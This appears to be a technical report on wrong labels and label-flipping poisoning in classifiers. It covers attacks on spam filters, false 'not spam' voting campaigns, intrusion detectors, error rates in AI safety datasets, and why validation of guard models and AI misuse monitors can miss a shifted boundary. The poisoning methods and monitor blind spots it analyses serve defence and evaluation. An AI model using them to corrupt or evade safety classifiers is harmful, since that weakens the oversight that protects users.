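In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, by adding spam messages full of words from legitimate email to its training data. They found that with 101 of these messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter marked so much legitimate email as "spam" or "unsure" that most users would have been better off without it.

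SpamBayes gives each word a score, which before smoothing is

share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate email containing it)

Suppose the training set holds 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 20 legitimate messages and two spam messages. Its score is 0.09. If 101 added spam messages contain the word, its score rises to 0.83, and the filter treats it as strong evidence of spam. A word that appears in 2,000 legitimate messages and 200 spam messages starts with the same score, but the same addition raises it only to 0.13. Rare words are therefore easy to corrupt, much as small groups of examples are in the majority theorem.

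The 1% figure also understates how much text the researchers added. The added messages were so long that when they made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original messages together. A developer who counted words rather than just messages would have noticed the addition at once.

In a second experiment, Nelson and colleagues tried to block one email at a time. They added 300 messages to a training set of 5,000. When these messages contained only 30% of the words in the target email, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the 20 targets. The researchers assumed throughout that the attacker's messages would be labelled as spam. They note that an attacker who could get messages labelled as legitimate might do more, including sending spam to people's inboxes.

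### False reports to email providers

Attackers have tried to corrupt the labels that spam filters learn from, but ordinary users can also corrupt them by not reporting messages. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) describes this problem at Gmail. Users report only the filter's mistakes, and many never report anything, so Google had to decide which unreported messages to treat as correctly classified. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam and Google treats the unreported copies as legitimate, most of the training examples of that spam have the wrong label. It is even harder to avoid labeling legitimate email as spam, because few people check their spam folder for it. Google used several rules of thumb to choose training messages that would limit these errors.

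Spammers have flipped labels on a large scale in a working system. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider and found bots using compromised accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. These votes mislabeled the spam, which let the senders keep sending it for longer. The researchers' detection method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false alarm rate of 0.17%.

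Gmail faced similar campaigns years later. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't give the number of false reports or say whether any attempt changed the filter. He recommends limiting how much of the training data can come from any small group of users or internet addresses, which would blunt this kind of attack.

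False reports can also make a system act against legitimate content. According to Bursztein, people file them to hurt competitors, take revenge or cover their tracks. In 2017, for example, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in app stores. Such campaigns aim to raise the false alarm rate, whereas the spammers want to raise the miss rate.

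### Malware and network intrusions

Malware detectors' training data can contain wrong labels even without an attacker. Joyce and colleagues, for example, describe malicious files that no antivirus product detected at first. Such errors always label malicious files as harmless, and they could leave a new malware family labelled almost entirely "harmless". How far they would move a detector's boundary would depend on how they were spread across families, so we can't work it out from the number of such files alone.

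*BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) simulated three organisations that build a shared intrusion detector without exchanging their network data. Each organisation trained a random forest of 100 decision trees on its own traffic, and the shared detector took a majority vote among all 300 trees. One organisation flipped a random share of its training labels, while the other two left theirs unchanged.

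| Labels flipped by one organisation | Accuracy of its own forest | Accuracy of the shared detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

The shared detector was safe because the honest organisations supplied 200 of the 300 trees. If two of the three organisations had flipped their labels, trees trained on flipped labels would have had the majority. Many shared detectors average the parameters of the participants' models instead of counting votes. Muallem and colleagues expect flipped labels to do more harm in those systems but haven't tested this.

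The dishonest organisation's own forest lost little accuracy when 20% of the labels were flipped, as expected from uniform noise. The result at 60% is harder to explain. With most labels wrong, a forest that followed the majority should have misclassified nearly everything, but this one was right 84% of the time. The researchers ran the experiment only once.

Accuracy is also a weak measure on this data. Attacks make up only about 20% of the traffic, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be about 80% accurate. Each type of attack was concentrated in one organisation's data, and the shared detector's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it missed more of the types that came mainly from the dishonest organisation.

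### How many labels in safety datasets are wrong?

Unlike experimenters, who choose how many labels to flip, the developer of a real classifier has to estimate how many are already wrong. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, ran an error-finding algorithm on 11 datasets for training harmless language models. It flagged an average of 6.16% of the labels.

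| Source | Labels flagged as wrong |
|---|---|
| Civil Comments, seven kinds of label | 2.2% to 5.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.5% |
| BeaverTails | 7.0% |
| Anthropic Red Team | 12.4% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.1% |

Seven of the 11 datasets contain the same collection of online comments with different labels. Counting that collection only once raises the average to 8.6%. These rates come from the algorithm, and people did not check all of the labels it flagged. Checking by hand is expensive. Zhu and colleagues estimate that ten judgements for every item in Civil Comments would cost about two million dollars.

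The algorithm estimates the error rate by comparing the labels of similar texts. Suppose that two similar texts have the same true label, and that each recorded label is wrong with probability e. The recorded labels then disagree with probability

2e(1 − e)

If the labels differ in 18% of such pairs, the error rate is 10%. Harmful and harmless texts may have different error rates, so the algorithm also uses groups of three. The label frequencies in single texts, pairs and triples give enough equations to estimate both error rates and the true share of harmful texts.

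This works only if similar texts have the same true label. Near the decision boundary, a small change in wording can make a harmless request harmful, so the algorithm can flag a correct label as an error. It can also miss errors that similar texts share. If annotators labelled every comment in some dialect as toxic, the labels would all match and the algorithm would not detect the errors.

Some of the flagged labels are plain mistakes. In one BeaverTails example, a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, the chatbot replies that this can't be done legally, and the label is "unsafe". Others are matters of judgement. One Civil Comments remark calls an analogy silly and flawed. Its original label was "toxic", and the algorithm changed it to "non-toxic". Many people would agree with the change, but an annotator with a strict view of civility could defend the original label.

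A label can also be right for one purpose and wrong for another. In the Anthropic data, crowd workers picked the more harmful of two answers, and the other became the "harmless" choice. Chehbouni and colleagues judged a random 10% of these choices, about 4,200 conversations, individually. They classed 43.7% as harmful and 44.5% as harmless only because the chatbot had failed to give a useful answer. The remaining 11.8% were what the dataset's creators had intended, such as a refusal or an explanation of why the request was harmful.

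Most of that 43.7% is not ordinary label error. The crowd workers were asked to pick the less harmful answer and may well have done so, and a reward model that learns from comparisons can use such labels correctly. But when a developer reuses the data to train a filter and treats the preferred answers as safe, more than four in ten of those "safe" examples would be mislabelled, if Chehbouni and colleagues are right. These errors would all push the filter towards missing harmful content.

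But their figure may be too high. The crowd workers had no definition of harm, and some of their supposedly harmful questions were tame, including one about alphabet soup. Chehbouni and colleagues accepted the crowd workers' idea of harm and checked whether the chatbot had refused to engage, so they may have counted some innocent answers as harmful. This could explain part of the gap between their 43.7% and the 15.1% Zhu and colleagues found in Anthropic's harmlessness data. Another part may come from errors the algorithm missed, since a mislabelled conversation in this dataset would often have mislabelled neighbours.

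Human relabelling doesn't remove the ambiguity, as disagreements among Ferrao and colleagues' annotators showed. When labels are ambiguous, a single error rate means little until the developer has written down what the classifier should flag. An audit that kept each annotator's answer would at least separate labels that nearly everyone rejects from those that people disagree about.

Other work describes the same weakness without measuring it. *Protect* (2025), which presents a set of filters for business use, describes the labels in many public safety datasets as noisy and too dependent on keywords. Its developers had a language model propose new labels and checked samples of the changes by hand. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined the documentation of 25 single-language portions of safety datasets. Datasets in languages with few digital resources were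 smaller and less thoroughly verified than those in major languages, so a guard model's training labels may be least reliable in the languages where it has the fewest examples.

### What operators have disclosed

The reports from Gmail and the other web mail provider show that people try to corrupt the labels of working filters. They include counts of attempts and suspect accounts but not the filters' miss rates before and after each campaign, so outsiders can't tell whether a campaign failed, succeeded briefly or did lasting damage.

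Operators have a reason to keep such details private. If a company published how many false reports it took to move its filter, spammers would know how many accounts they need. Taylor and colleagues considered sorting Gmail's spam folder by score, which would have made legitimate messages easier to find, but warned that spammers could use the order to test their emails. Bursztein likewise advises companies to give attackers as little feedback as possible.

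The results above for guard models, reward models and intrusion detectors come from experiments on public data. A company's private labels may be better, because it can pay specialists and write detailed rules, or worse, because it has to label new kinds of attack quickly. Outsiders can audit Anthropic's preference data, which it released, but not the private data behind most commercial filters.

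## When does validation fail to notice?

Developers validate a classifier by comparing its answers with the labels on held-out examples. This comparison can miss a shifted boundary for five reasons. The held-out data may repeat the label errors in the training data, be missing the same kinds of input, or contain too few harmful examples. The developer may also report an average that hides the errors that matter, or set the threshold using wrong labels. Each problem can be detected, but most of the checks need a few hundred independently labelled examples. When harm is rare, finding that many harmful examples can mean reading thousands of inputs.

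### Validation labels with the same errors

Developers usually split one labelled dataset into training and validation sets, so both contain the same kinds of error. Suppose 20% of the harmful examples in the running example are labelled "harmless" in both sets. The errors in the training set move the boundary from x = 0 to x = 0.26. The table shows the accuracy a developer would measure for each boundary with different validation labels.

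| Validation labels | Boundary at 0 | Boundary at 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 84.1% | 83.4% |
| 20% of both classes flipped | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| 20% of harmful flipped | 77.3% | 77.9% |

In the last row, the skewed classifier scores higher than the correct one. Each harmful example labelled "harmless" counts in favour of a classifier that misses it. More validation data would make the wrong choice more certain. Diochnos explains that uniform noise lowers both scores but keeps them in the right order.

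*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey, says that robustness to label noise is typically measured by accuracy on clean, unbiased examples, or by validation accuracy when no test data are available. Validation accuracy is a safe substitute only for some kinds of noise, though *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that it is safe quite generally. That paper proves that the classifier with the highest accuracy on noisy labels also has the highest accuracy on clean ones, if the noise is class-conditional and the correct label is the most common one within each class.

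The last row of the table meets that condition, because 80% of the harmful labels and all of the harmless ones are correct. The wrong classifier still scores higher, so the proof must need another assumption. Assuming that the classes don't overlap would be enough, but they usually do overlap in the inputs to a content filter.

Even without overlap, the guarantee covers only the best possible classifier. Suppose classifier A misses 10% of harmful inputs and raises no false alarms, while B misses none and flags 7% of harmless inputs. If harmful and harmless inputs are equally common, A's true error is 5% and B's is 3.5%. If 20% of the harmful labels are then flipped to harmless, A's measured error is 13% and B's is 13.5%, so A looks better.

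Measuring each class separately solves only part of the problem. In the running example, the skewed classifier's measured miss rate of 22.8% is still correct, because the remaining "harmful" labels are a random sample of harmful inputs. But the correct classifier appears to have a false alarm rate of 27.2% instead of 15.9%, because many of its apparent false alarms are harmful inputs labeled harmless. If a whole malware family is labeled harmless, the measured miss rate also excludes misses on that family.

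People can check for flipped labels by relabeling a random sample from each class without seeing the existing labels. In the running example, one in six "harmless" labels is wrong, so a sample of 100 of these labels would contain about 17 errors. If only 1% of inputs were harmful, one in 500 "harmless" labels would be wrong, and a reviewer would have to read about 1,500 for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

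### Errors in well-known test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each one, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was reviewed. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. About half of the reviewed labels were wrong by this standard.

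"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the test sets it examined, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for a collection of sketches. These are minimum figures because workers checked only the labels that an algorithm had flagged. The figures also include labels that workers disagreed about. In a set of 25,000 film reviews, 2.9% of the labels were counted as wrong, but workers agreed on the opposite label for only 0.7% of the reviews. For the other 2.2%, no answer had a majority.

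Correcting the test labels did not change how models ranked on the two image benchmarks that Northcutt and colleagues studied in detail. But on the mislabelled images, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. The larger networks had learned systematic mistakes in the training labels, and this raised their scores because the test labels contained the same mistakes. If the share of mislabelled test images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, rose by 6%, the small ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels, but a developer who had only the original labels would still choose ResNet-50.

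This matters for safety classifiers because their labels are often worse, as Zhu and colleagues' audit suggests.

### Reference labels from another model

Shared errors become more likely when a model supplies the reference labels, since related models tend to make similar mistakes. Anthropic's self-assessment system, in which Claude judges its own conversations, was evaluated this way. Its 78% detection rate, mentioned earlier, is the share of a stronger classifier's flags that it reproduced. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share was 94% for high-priority conversations and that the false positive rate was 1%.

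*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking what any safety evaluation measured and what claims that supports. This evaluation measured agreement between two models. That supports the claim that a check that uses few resources can largely substitute for one that uses many, but it doesn't show what share of harmful conversations either model catches.

Suppose that the stronger classifier catches a share r of all harmful conversations and never flags a harmless one, and that self-assessment catches a share u of those the stronger classifier misses. Then

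true detection rate = 0.78r + u(1 − r)

The true rate lies between 70% and 80% if r is 90%, but could be anywhere from 47% to 87% if r is 60%. We cannot infer r or u from agreement between the models.

The value of u may be low. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, a more capable model called Claude Mythos Preview wrote the training examples, so Claude may inherit its blind spots. In the same report, the detection rate was about 16% for the smallest of four models and 96% for the largest. Larger models may understand harm better, or they may just be better at reproducing another model's judgements, as Northcutt and colleagues' larger networks reproduced labelling mistakes. When Anthropic removed all training examples of cyberattacks or of fraud, detection of the missing kind hardly fell, which suggests real understanding.

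Errors in the reference classifier can also make the classifier being tested look worse than it is. If the reference misses a harmful conversation, a correct flag on that conversation counts as a false positive. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify.

Human reviewers can settle the disagreements, but conversations that neither model flags are much harder to check. If the reference flags 100 of 100,000 conversations, then at the reported rates self-assessment would flag 78 of those and about 1,000 others. Reviewers could read all of the disputed conversations, but nearly 99,000 would remain that neither model flagged. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of those and found nothing harmful, the rest could still include about 300 harmful conversations, three times as many as the reference flagged.

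### Averages that hide the damage

If a classifier starts misclassifying every example from a group that makes up a share β of the test data, its overall accuracy falls by at most β. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, non-toxic comments about Buddhism made up 0.12% of the training data. If they were equally rare in the test data, the 82-point drop in accuracy on them would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

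When harm is rare, the average can improve as the classifier gets worse at detecting harmful inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs in the running example are harmful and the boundary moves from 0 to 0.26.

| Measure | Boundary at 0 | Boundary at 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 89.4% |
| F1 for harmful inputs | 0.096 | 0.127 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Miss rate | 15.9% | 22.8% |
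| False alarm rate | 15.9% | 10.5% |

Accuracy rises because 99% of inputs are harmless and the filter now flags fewer of them. A filter that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate. F1 also rises, largely because there are fewer false positives. The area under the ROC curve measures only how well the scores rank harmful inputs above harmless ones, so it can't show that the boundary has moved. A developer who tracked all three metrics would probably approve the change.

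Whether the change is bad depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. If 1% of inputs are harmful and a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best boundary is at 0. A measure with those weights would show a 5% rise in total harm. Developers who can't agree on a weight can report the two error rates separately.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten published guard models. The LlamaGuard models passed 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. If 1% of prompts were harmful, a guard that passed 97% of harmless prompts and caught 4.5% of harmful ones would still be 96% accurate.

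### Groups that nobody has defined

Separate error rates for harmful and harmless inputs are still averages, so they can hide failures in a small group within either class. In 2020 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described this problem in medical imaging as "hidden stratification". In one of their examples, a classifier detected collapsed lungs much better on X-rays showing a chest drain, a treatment for the condition, than on those without one. The overall score therefore overstated how well the classifier worked for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

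Attackers who poison a single group rely on this weakness. They try to avoid what Jagielski and colleagues call collateral damage, meaning any harm to other inputs.

If the groups are known, a complete failure in one of them can be detected with very few examples. A classifier with a normal miss rate of 15.9% would miss all five of five harmful examples from a group only once in 10,000 times. That result would be significant even if a developer tested 100 groups and divided the usual 5% significance level by 100. Detecting a modest rise in one group's miss rate takes hundreds of examples from that group.

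If the vulnerable groups aren't known, developers can cluster the inputs by how the classifier represents them internally and measure the errors in each cluster. Jagielski and colleagues used this method to find groups to attack. The measurement requires correct labels, because a cluster with consistently wrong labels will appear to have no errors.

### Too few harmful examples

Suppose a developer knows that the miss rate should be p₀ and wants to detect a rise to p₁. A standard approximation gives the number of harmful examples needed for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in a two-sided test at the 5% level:

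n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The table applies it to the running example, where p₀ is 15.9%. The last column assumes that 1% of inputs are harmful and that the developer labels inputs at random.

| Harmful training labels flipped | Miss rate | Harmful examples needed | Random inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.7% | 1,340 | 134,000 |
| 20% | 22.8% | 240 | 24,000 |
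| 40% | 42.3% | 20 | 2,000 |

Accuracy is far less sensitive. If the classes are equally common, detecting its fall from 84.1% to 83.4% in the 20% case would take about 17,000 examples.

Running both classifiers on the same examples helps, because the developer can ignore those on which they agree. Young compares guard models with McNemar's test, which counts only the examples that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. In the running example, whenever the two classifiers disagree on a harmful example, the skewed one misses it and the correct one catches it. About 110 harmful examples would then be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Real pairs of classifiers disagree in both directions, so detecting a difference between them takes more examples.

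Detection rates for small categories are especially uncertain. Several of the categories that Young wrote new prompts for contain only ten prompts. If a guard catches three of the ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

A perfect result can also mean little if the test set is small. If a classifier produces no false positives on n harmless examples, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so 300 examples can't rule out a rate of 1%. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons caught 94.8% of harmful queries in tests, with no false positives. The lack of false positives is more reassuring the more harmless queries the tests included.

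### Inputs missing from both datasets

The nuclear classifier's test had another limit. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a US government agency, spent a year developing a list of warning signs. According to Axios, Anthropic used synthetic prompts based on the list both to train the classifier and to test it. If the list left out some way of asking for weapons advice, the classifier wasn't trained on it and the test could not reveal the gap.

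Suppose that, in the running example, the validation set also lacks the inputs between x = −1 and x = 1 that the developer discarded earlier. Every boundary in that range then scores 95.6% in validation, but accuracy in use would be 84.1% with the boundary at 0 and 73.9% with it at −1 or 1.

Testing on new prompts can reveal the problem. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard model in Young's test, scored 91.0% on prompts from public collections but only 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. The margin of error on the smaller set is about eight points, so chance can't explain the drop. Young suspects that the model's training data included some of the public prompts.

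The two sets also differ in how they present requests and in their mix of classes. Of the new prompts, 135 were harmful, and about half presented requests as research or business, which makes harm harder to recognise. The public set included several hundred harmless conversations. Part of the 57-point gap therefore probably reflects harder prompts and a different class mix, and the experiment can't separate these effects from that of prior exposure.

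Testing on newer files, as EMBER2024's split by date allows, doesn't fill such a gap if the whole dataset leaves out doubtful files.

A developer can look for gaps in the validation set without any labels by training a second classifier to distinguish validation inputs from recent inputs from actual use. If it does better than chance, the sets differ, and the inputs it most confidently identifies as coming from actual use show what the validation set lacks. In the example with discarded inputs, this method would reveal that nearly half of real inputs fall in a range with no validation examples. People then have to label some of those inputs, because the comparison doesn't show whether the safety classifier handles them correctly.

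### Thresholds set on wrong labels

A classifier trained on perfect labels can still have the wrong boundary if the developer chooses its threshold using faulty validation labels. If 20% of the harmful validation labels are flipped, the threshold with the highest measured accuracy puts the boundary at 0.26, the same place it would be if the training labels had been wrong.

Label errors do more damage when the developer aims for a very low false alarm rate. Suppose the developer in the running example sets the threshold so that the classifier flags 1% of validation examples labelled "harmless". If some examples with that label are really harmful, they tend to get high scores, and the developer has to raise the threshold to stay at 1%.

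| "Harmless" validation examples that are harmful | Boundary | True false alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | x = 1.33 | 1.00% | 62.8% |
| 1% | x = 1.47 | 0.69% | 67.9% |
| 5% | x = 1.95 | 0.16% | 83.0% |
| 16.7% | x = 2.56 | 0.02% | 94.1% |

The last row corresponds to flipping 20% of the harmful labels when the classes are equally common. The classifier ranks inputs as well as before, but it catches 5.9% of harmful inputs instead of 37.2%. The false alarm rate measured in validation is exactly 1% in every row because the developer chose the threshold to produce that rate.

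This problem takes little work to check for. Out of 10,000 validation examples labeled harmless, the classifier flags only 100, and a person can read all of them. In the 5% row, about 85 of those 100 apparent false alarms would be mislabeled harmful inputs that the classifier caught.

Wrong validation labels can also cancel Natarajan and colleagues' weighting correction when a developer tunes it by cross-validation. If the validation labels have the same flips as the training labels and the developer tunes for ordinary accuracy, equal weights will tend to score best, and equal weights apply no correction.

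### Building a trusted set

A trusted set is a set of examples whose labels someone has checked independently of the process that labelled the training data. It should start with a random sample of recent inputs from actual use, including some that the current filter blocked. User reports alone are not enough, because users report only some mistakes and attackers can file false reports.

If harm is rare, a developer can save work by labelling more of the inputs likely to be informative. In the running example with 1% harmful inputs, 86% of the misses fall just below the boundary, between x = −1 and x = 0, but only 34% of all inputs do. The developer could label every sampled input above x = −1 and one in ten of those below it, then count each labelled input from the lower group ten times. Skipping the inputs below x = −1 would hide any group there that the classifier confidently mistakes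 for harmless.

Reviewers need a written definition of harm, and they should not see the existing label or the classifier's score. Every example they call harmful should be reviewed a second time. If 1% of inputs are harmful and reviewers wrongly call 1% of the harmless ones harmful, about half of the examples labeled harmful in the trusted set will be harmless. The correct classifier's measured miss rate would then be about 50% instead of 15.9%. Agreement among reviewers reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. Northcutt and colleagues found a few wrong corrections even where all five workers had agreed.

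Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty, and measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. For a safety classifier, that means reporting the miss rate and false alarm rate, each with a confidence interval, for the whole trusted set and for every group large enough to measure. With 240 harmful examples and a miss rate of 15.9%, the interval is about ±4.6 percentage points.

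The developer should use one part of the trusted set to choose the threshold and another to measure the result. The first part can also show whether the current boundary is in the right place. In the running example, logistic regression fitted to 1,000 correctly labelled inputs, half of them harmful, would put the boundary within about 0.09 of the right position 95% of the time, which is precise enough to detect a shift of 0.26. With a large guard model, the developer can fit the same kind of regression to the model's scores instead of retraining the model.

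Validation can miss a malware family that the model consistently scores as harmless. To look for such errors, the developer can train a second classifier on independently labelled data and have people label the inputs on which the two disagree. The direction of the disagreements is more useful than the second classifier's overall accuracy, which will often be lower because independent labels are expensive and it has fewer of them. If the deployed classifier passes many harmful inputs that the second one flags, and seldom flags harmful inputs that the second one passes, its boundary has probably shifted so that it misses more harmful inputs.

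## How is sensitivity to label noise measured?

The most direct way to measure a classifier's sensitivity to wrong labels is to flip some training labels on purpose, retrain, and see what changes. But retraining takes a lot of compute, and random flips rarely hit the most harmful combination of labels. Researchers have therefore also developed ways to estimate the effect of a single label, to search for the fewest flips that change a prediction, and to prove that no small number of flips can change it. These methods can produce very different results for the same classifier because some describe typical errors and others describe the worst case.

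### Noise sweeps

In a noise sweep, the developer flips a known share of the training labels at random, retrains the classifier, and measures its miss rate and false alarm rate on a trusted set. Doing this at several flip rates, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, gives a curve for each kind of error.

Each flip rate needs several runs with different random flips. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) flipped 10% of the labels of a small spam dataset and repeated the experiment 40 times. If the miss rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a developer with five runs at each flip rate can't reliably detect a difference of less than about three points. With 40 runs, the limit is just under one point.

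The starting point of the curve is rarely free of noise. If a share η₀ of the labels is already wrong at random and the developer flips another share η₁, some of the new flips correct old errors, and the total is

η₀ + η₁ − 2η₀η₁

If 8% of the labels are already wrong, randomly flipping 10% of all labels produces about 16.4% noise, because some flips correct existing errors. If the developer normally chooses the classification threshold using validation labels from the same source as the training labels, the sweep should flip those validation labels too. Otherwise, it misses the effect of label noise on the choice of threshold.

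Most published sweeps, including Na's test of guard models, use uniform noise. The slope of such a sweep does little to predict the effect of other kinds of label error. The table shows miss rates and false alarm rates in the running example, assuming unlimited data and a flexible classifier.

| Labels flipped | Threshold | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes | 0.5 | 15.9 / 15.9 | 15.9 / 15.9 | 15.9 / 15.9 | 15.9 / 15.9 |
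| Both classes | 0.2 | 4.5 / 37.9 | 3.6 / 42.3 | 2.4 / 48.9 | 0 / 100 |
| Harmful only | 0.5 | 15.9 / 15.9 | 17.2 / 14.6 | 18.7 / 13.3 | 22.8 / 10.5 |

A developer who ran only the sweep in the first row would miss the damage in the other two. If a real sweep of that kind shows damage, the cause may be a shortage of data. The developer can check this by repeating the sweep on half the training set. A steeper curve on the smaller set suggests that more data would help.

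A uniform sweep is even less informative about flips that someone chooses deliberately. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) attacked a classifier trained on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. They chose a separate set of flips for each test photograph, and could change the prediction for more than 99% of the photographs by flipping at most 23 labels each time, or 1.3% of the training set.

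A useful set of sweeps therefore includes:

- flips in harmful examples only, and then in harmless examples only;
- flips concentrated on examples near the boundary, or labels from annotators who disagreed with the final verdict;
- flips within one subpopulation, with error rates measured on that group;
- flips far from the boundary, as a crude imitation of an attacker.

Testing four flip patterns at three flip rates, with five runs each, takes 60 training runs, plus five without flips. That is easy for a spam filter but takes a lot of compute for a large guard model. The sweeps also cover only the patterns that the developer thought of.

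### Estimating the noise rate

To use a sweep, the developer needs to know roughly how many labels are already wrong. Diochnos describes a procedure by Angluin and Laird that finds an upper limit on the rate of uniform noise without trusted labels. It tries guesses of 25%, 37.5%, 43.75% and so on, each halving the distance to 50%. For each guess, it draws a new sample and finds the lowest rate at which any candidate rule disagrees with the labels. It stops once that rate is far enough below the guess. The table gives the figures for 1,000 candidate rules and a 5% risk of failure.

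| Guess | Examples needed | Accept if lowest disagreement is below |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 362 | 12.5% |
| 37.5% | 1,534 | 31.3% |
| 43.75% | 6,491 | 40.6% |

Under uniform noise, every rule's expected disagreement rate is at least the noise rate. So if the guess is too low, no rule should fall below the cut-off unless the sample is badly unrepresentative. The samples are large enough to keep the risk of such a sample under 5% across all rounds.

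The procedure returns a loose upper limit on the noise rate. With 10% noise, it will probably stop at 25%. A developer who puts 25% into Angluin and Laird's formula for the size of the training set, with the same 1,000 rules and a target error of 5%, would collect 33,900 examples instead of the 13,200 required for 10%. Diochnos proves that if the procedure succeeds, the distance between the returned limit and 50% is at least a quarter of the distance between the true noise rate and 50%. The developer would therefore collect at most 16 times as many examples as the true rate requires.

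If the classes overlap, the limit is still valid for uniform noise but even looser. In the running example, the best rule's error of 15.9% raises the limit to 37.5% even when no labels are wrong.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can make the limit too low. If annotators label a whole malware family "harmless" and some rule does too, the rule agrees with all the wrong labels, so the procedure doesn't count them.

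Relabelling a random sample avoids these assumptions and gives separate flip rates for each class. If reviewers find 250 truly harmful examples and 50 of them had the label "harmless", the estimated flip rate for harmful examples is 20%, give or take five points. The developer can use the two rates to set Natarajan and colleagues' weights or to choose the flip rates for a sweep. When harm is rare, the reviewers need to sample separately from the examples with each recorded label and weight the results by how common that label is.

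### The influence of a single label

A sweep shows what many flips do together. To estimate what one flip does without retraining, Koh and Liang adapted influence functions, a technique from statistics. Suppose that a classifier has learned from n examples and that someone changes the label of example x from y to y′. The estimated change in the classifier's loss on a test example is

−(1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × [∇L(x, y′) − ∇L(x, y)]

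The symbol ∇L is the gradient of the loss, a list of how fast the loss rises as each parameter of the classifier increases. The term in square brackets is the gradient under the new label minus the gradient under the old one. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss averaged over the training set, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the bracketed term by H⁻¹ and by −1/n gives the estimated change in the parameters. Multiplying that change by the test example's gradient gives the estimated change in that example's loss.

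For logistic regression, changing a label from "harmful" to "harmless" makes the term in brackets equal to x, the example's features plus a constant. In the running example, which has 1,000 training inputs, the fitted probability of harm is 1/(1 + e^(−(b + wx))), where the intercept b is about 0 and the slope w is about 2. Flipping the label of a harmful example at x = 1 lowers b by about 0.009 and w by about 0.015, which moves the boundary to the right by less than 0.005.

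A developer can replace the single test example with the average over all harmful examples in the trusted set. The result estimates how much each label affects the loss on harmful inputs in general. A rise in loss does not always mean more misses, because the classifier's answer changes only when the score crosses the threshold.

Inverting H directly is far too slow for a network with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang instead approximated the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient once for each test example. Each training example then takes one gradient and one multiplication.

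For logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the actual effect of removing single examples and retraining. For a small neural network, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.86, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, so this is weak evidence about modern guard models. For a linear SVM, the estimates were far too large until the hinge loss was replaced with a smooth approximation.

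### Where influence estimates fail

The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss, an assumption that neural networks violate. It also assumes that the change is small, which isn't true when many labels are flipped.

In the running example, flipping 20% of the harmful labels means 100 flips among the 1,000 inputs. Adding up the estimates for the individual flips gives a slope of 0.50 and a boundary at x = 1.79, while retraining gives a slope of about 1.21 and a boundary near 0.52. The sum is wrong because every estimate uses the resistance of the original fit, and that resistance changes as the labels change. Adding up separate effects is exact for least squares, because its fitted parameters are a linear function of the labels. Even the retrained boundary is further out than the 0.26 given earlier for a flexible classifier, because a logistic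 curve can't level off at 80% as the share of inputs labeled harmful does.

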